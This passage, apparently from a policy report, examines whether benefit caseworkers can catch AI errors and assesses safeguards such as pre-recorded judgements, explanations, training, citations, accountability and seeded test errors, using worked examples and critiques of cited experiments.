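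Green would shift the burden to the agency. Before adopting an algorithm, the agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public would also have to be able to review and approve the plan. Johannes Walter, a researcher at the German institute ZEW, expresses a similar concern in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*: "Too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea."

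The best reply to Green is that people do catch errors under some conditions. Allegheny County's hotline staff were less likely to follow a score when it was faulty, and the people who reviewed default judgments caught most of the AI's mistakes. Both groups could check the output against records that did not depend on it. These cases show that people can sometimes oversee algorithms, but they are consistent with Green's proposal, which would still require an agency to show that its own caseworkers have such records and the time to use them.

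To establish the first flaw for benefit offices, Green's side would need to show that trained caseworkers fail even with enough time, real authority and independent evidence. Much of the research on automation bias used online workers who had none of these. To establish the second, Green's side would need to show that agencies adopt or keep systems they would otherwise reject. Officials in Michigan and Britain reassure the public by saying that a human makes the decision, but that does not show they would have dropped the software if they could not offer that reassurance.

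Defenders of oversight would need to show that caseworkers correct more decisions than they wrongly change. Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. Caseworkers who correct half of the wrong ones and wrongly change 3 percent of the right ones fix 50 decisions and introduce 27 errors. If an improved version makes only 50 errors, the same caseworkers fix 25 and introduce about 29. Oversight would then slightly reduce accuracy, although it could still be worthwhile if the errors it fixed were more harmful than those it caused.

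### Recording a judgement before seeing the output

Safeguards are meant to help caseworkers tell correct AI outputs from incorrect ones. None of the main tests below involved people who decide benefit claims, so the tests show what might work in a benefit office but not how large the effect would be.

If caseworkers record their own judgement before seeing the software's answer, they cannot anchor on that answer, and the agency can later see when the software changed their minds. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this as one of three designs intended to make people think before accepting an AI's answer. The 199 participants were online workers who answered questions about nutrition. Taken together, the designs reduced overreliance compared with simply showing people the AI's answer and an explanation, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that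 reduced it most.

Caseworkers may dislike the extra step too. Caseworkers in Fribourg largely refused to fill in a questionnaire before seeing the prediction until their supervisors insisted. If recording a judgement takes two minutes, a caseworker with 30 claims a day spends an hour a day on it. People may also defend a first judgement because they have committed to it, as the Colorado child welfare teams seemed to do when they explained away scores that contradicted their decisions. Recording a judgement first could therefore replace some overreliance with underreliance.

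### Explanations and confidence scores

An explanation can help a caseworker catch a mistake. If software shows that it flagged a claim because of high wages in March, the caseworker can check the pay stub and see that the amount was a single back payment. But an explanation can also make a wrong answer more persuasive.

*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) summarises two earlier experiments in which AI explanations had little benefit. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, explanations made people more willing to accept the AI's help but no more accurate. In the other, by Zhang and colleagues, people predicted incomes, and explanations had no significant effect on how much they trusted the AI. In a benefit agency, caseworkers also need time to read each explanation, and someone has to check that it describes what the model really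 did.

Daish and colleagues then tested a different kind of explanation, a chart showing how biased the AI was and against which ethnic group. They recruited 48 non-experts online in the United States, half Black and half white, to decide whether to grant offenders parole. The offenders' profiles came from real criminal records, which the researchers had altered so that race and sex were unrelated to reoffending. The AI was simulated. Its recommendations were right exactly half the time, and a random number generator produced the charts.

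| | No AI | AI recommendation | Recommendation and fairness chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per person | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Correct decisions | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
| Correct share of parole refusals | 45.3% | 53.5% | 62.8% |
| Accuracy gap by race | 26.6 points | 16.7 points | 11.1 points |
| Accuracy gap by sex | 24.5 points | 17.2 points | 11.0 points |
| Gap expected by chance alone | 27 points | 19 points | 14 points |
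| Agreement with the AI | n/a | 58.9% | 56.6% |
| Usability score out of 100 | 75.8 | 72.8 | 65.2 |

The fairness charts did not significantly reduce automation bias, which Daish and colleagues measured as the rate of agreement with the AI (p = 0.305). Because the AI was right half the time, people who ignored it would have agreed with it in 50 percent of cases. Without the charts, the agreement rate was 58.9 percent, as it would be if people had switched to the AI's answer in about 18 percent of disagreements. With the charts, the equivalent switching rate is 13 percent. The charts also made the tool significantly harder to use.

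The paper's main conclusion is that the charts made decisions fairer, because the accuracy gaps by race and sex were smaller with them. However, the gaps would have shrunk anyway because participants made more decisions in each successive condition. With 8 decisions, a person judged 4 Black and 4 white offenders. Getting 3 right in one group and 2 in the other produces a gap of 25 points, which could easily be due to luck. Over 32 decisions, luck largely evens out.

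The row for chance alone is this report's own calculation, based on the assumption that people are right 60 percent of the time whatever the offender's race or sex. Unbiased people with that accuracy would have produced gaps at least as large as those in the experiment. Daish and colleagues say that a simulation before the study found no significant effect of the differing numbers of decisions, but this is hard to reconcile with the calculation. The experiment therefore provides no good evidence that the charts reduced bias, or that participants were biased to begin with.

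The improvement in parole refusals is also doubtful. Half the offenders had reoffended, so people who are right 60 percent of the time should get more than half of their refusals right, not 45.3 percent. If the researchers scored participants who refused nobody as zero, the condition with only eight decisions would look worst for that reason alone.

Confidence scores are meant to direct caseworkers' attention to the cases where the AI is least certain. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the scores helped people judge when to trust the AI but did not make the final decisions more accurate. One reason may be that people need knowledge the AI lacks in order to correct it. The participants, online workers predicting strangers' incomes, had little such knowledge, while a caseworker with an employer's letter has more.

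A confidence score also has to be accurate. When the software reports 70 percent confidence, about 70 in 100 of those outputs should be right, and an agency would have to check this again whenever benefit rules changed. Caseworkers could also misread the score, as the Colorado teams did with risk scores.

### Warnings and training

A warning is the cheapest way for a provider to address the AI Act's awareness duty. In *Automation Bias and Errors*, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000) tested a more thorough approach, teaching students doing simulated flight tasks about automation bias and the mistakes it causes. This made the students less likely to follow wrong advice, but no better at noticing problems that the system had failed to report. In a benefit office, a warning might similarly help caseworkers reject false flags but not find mistakes in unflagged claims.

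The students who worked in pairs made as many of both kinds of error as those who worked alone, so adding a second caseworker may not solve the problem. Someone who checks the claim separately might do better than a partner at the same screen. A warning that appears on every claim also doesn't help caseworkers tell which claims need closer checking.

Training can let people experience the system's failures instead of only hearing about them. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008), 24 people used an automated aid to diagnose faults in a simulated plant. Those who had seen the aid fail during training later checked its advice more thoroughly, but still did not check everything they should have.

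Training for benefit caseworkers could use practice claims on which the software is sometimes wrong and sometimes gives a surprising but correct answer, so that caseworkers do not simply learn to reject flags. The main drawback is that training takes time away from claims, and the agency would have to repeat it when the software changed. Teaching caseworkers the benefit rules may be at least as useful.

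### Citations to the rule

When a chatbot links each answer to the policy manual, the caseworker can check the answer against the manual. The link is particularly useful when the answer misstates a rule, but less so when the answer quotes a real rule, such as the medical deduction, that does not apply to the claimant. The caseworker then has to read the conditions around the quoted sentence and compare them with the claimant's file.

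Citing sources is the safeguard most closely connected to benefit work, but there is hardly any evidence that it helps. Nava's chatbot cited vetted sources during its pilot with caseworkers in Los Angeles, who advised clients and did not decide claims. No comparison group used the same chatbot without citations, so the pilot cannot show whether the citations reduced mistakes. Links may even increase overreliance if people take them as proof without opening them.

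An agency could test this by giving caseworkers the same wrong answers with and without citations and recording how often they opened the source. If checking a source takes one minute, a caseworker who asks ten questions a day would spend ten minutes checking, but someone who looked up every routine answer might save no time by using the chatbot.

### Accountability announced beforehand

People who know in advance that they will have to justify a decision have more reason to look for contrary evidence. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) found that making participants in a simulated flight task accountable for overall performance or decision accuracy reduced automation bias. The participants were not benefit staff, and the result depends on what people are accountable for. An agency that judges caseworkers on how fast they close claims may get less checking.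 Fribourg's caseworkers seem to have moved their effort to cases where they could be blamed for a poor result.

In *Can accountability moderate decision-makers' biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?*, Busuioc and Alon-Barkat describe repeating their Dutch school-board experiment to test whether accountability reduces selective adherence. In the new version, a randomly chosen group is told beforehand that they will be accountable for their decision. The abstract gives no results or sample size, so the study cannot yet count as evidence that accountability works.

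In the earlier results, Dutch citizens dropped the lowest-scoring teacher 3.7 percentage points more often when she had a Moroccan-Dutch name. Even if accountability eliminated this gap, a new experiment would need about 8,600 participants, compared with 792 in the earlier analysis, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change with the usual statistical test. A smaller study that found no effect would therefore provide little evidence about whether accountability works.

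Accountability can also lead caseworkers to protect themselves, for example by following the software if managers question only overrides. If an inquiry is more likely to criticise wrongful refusals, caseworkers may approve claims they should have checked. An agency could reduce this pressure by reviewing the quality of the reasoning in a random sample of decisions, whatever the caseworker decided.

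### Written reasons for overrides

Requiring a written reason for overriding the software can make a caseworker reconsider the override, and it gives the agency information about the software's faults. But it also makes disagreeing with the software more work than agreeing, which discouraged disagreement in the greenhouse gas experiment and may have done so in Polish job centres. Only the experiment isolates the effect of the extra work, and its participants were not benefit staff.

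Requiring reasons for both accepting and overriding a recommendation would remove the imbalance but add a lot of work. An agency could instead require them for every override and a random sample of acceptances. If staff override 20 of 1,000 recommendations, sampling 20 acceptances would double the number of written reasons but leave 960 decisions with no added paperwork. Some imbalance would remain, because staff would have to explain every override but only about 2 percent of acceptances. A larger sample would reduce it further but add more work.

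Tick-box reasons would take less time, but the Swedish agency's records show that they are useful only if the agency collects them for the decisions it wants to understand. The agency would learn almost nothing from a box marked "disagree with system".

### Seeded errors

People often miss things that they rarely see. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for objects in cluttered images. They missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only 1 percent did. A caseworker whose software is almost always right may stop noticing its errors for the same reason.

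Airports try to keep X-ray screeners alert by inserting pictures of weapons into scans of real bags, then telling the screeners whether they spotted them. A benefit agency could do something similar by giving caseworkers invented claims with wrong AI outputs attached. This would also give the agency a set of cases in which it knows the software was wrong, which ordinary records don't provide.

Such a test needs enough seeded errors. If a caseworker catches 15 of 20, the rate is 75 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 51 to 91 percent. The results are therefore better for judging an office than for disciplining an individual. The agency would also have to keep the invented files out of its payment system and pay staff for the time they spend reviewing them. Using real claims would be riskier, because a family could lose its benefit if a caseworker missed an error.

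If the agency plants only incorrect outputs in caseworkers' files, they could learn to reject the software's output too readily. The agency should therefore also plant correct outputs that look surprising, and count how often staff wrongly reject them. DWP mixes ordinary requests with high-risk ones, which serves a similar purpose, except that its staff never see the score.

### Reducing one error can increase the other

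*Automation Bias in the AI Act* warns that providers may encourage people to reject outputs too often, because the law mentions overreliance but not underreliance. The paper notes that this omission may reflect a deliberate preference for human autonomy, even if it leads to some human error. However, the agency, not the provider, has to deal with the extra mistakes, and claimants may lose out when a caseworker rejects a correct output in their favour.

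The greenhouse gas experiment provides randomised evidence of the trade-off, since making rejection easier led people to reject more correct suggestions as well as more wrong ones. In the earlier example, where 100 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, suppose a warning leads caseworkers to correct 60 percent of the errors instead of 50 percent, but also to wrongly override 5 percent of the right recommendations instead of 3 percent. They would then correct 60 errors instead of 50 and introduce 45 instead of 27. Overreliance would fall, but the total number of wrong decisions would rise from 77 to 85.

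An agency might still prefer this result if the ten extra corrections prevented wrongful refusals and most of the 18 extra mistakes were small overpayments. The trade-off would not be worthwhile if the extra mistakes were refusals of payments the software had correctly recommended. The agency can distinguish these cases only if it measures both rates and records whether each mistake went for or against the claimant.
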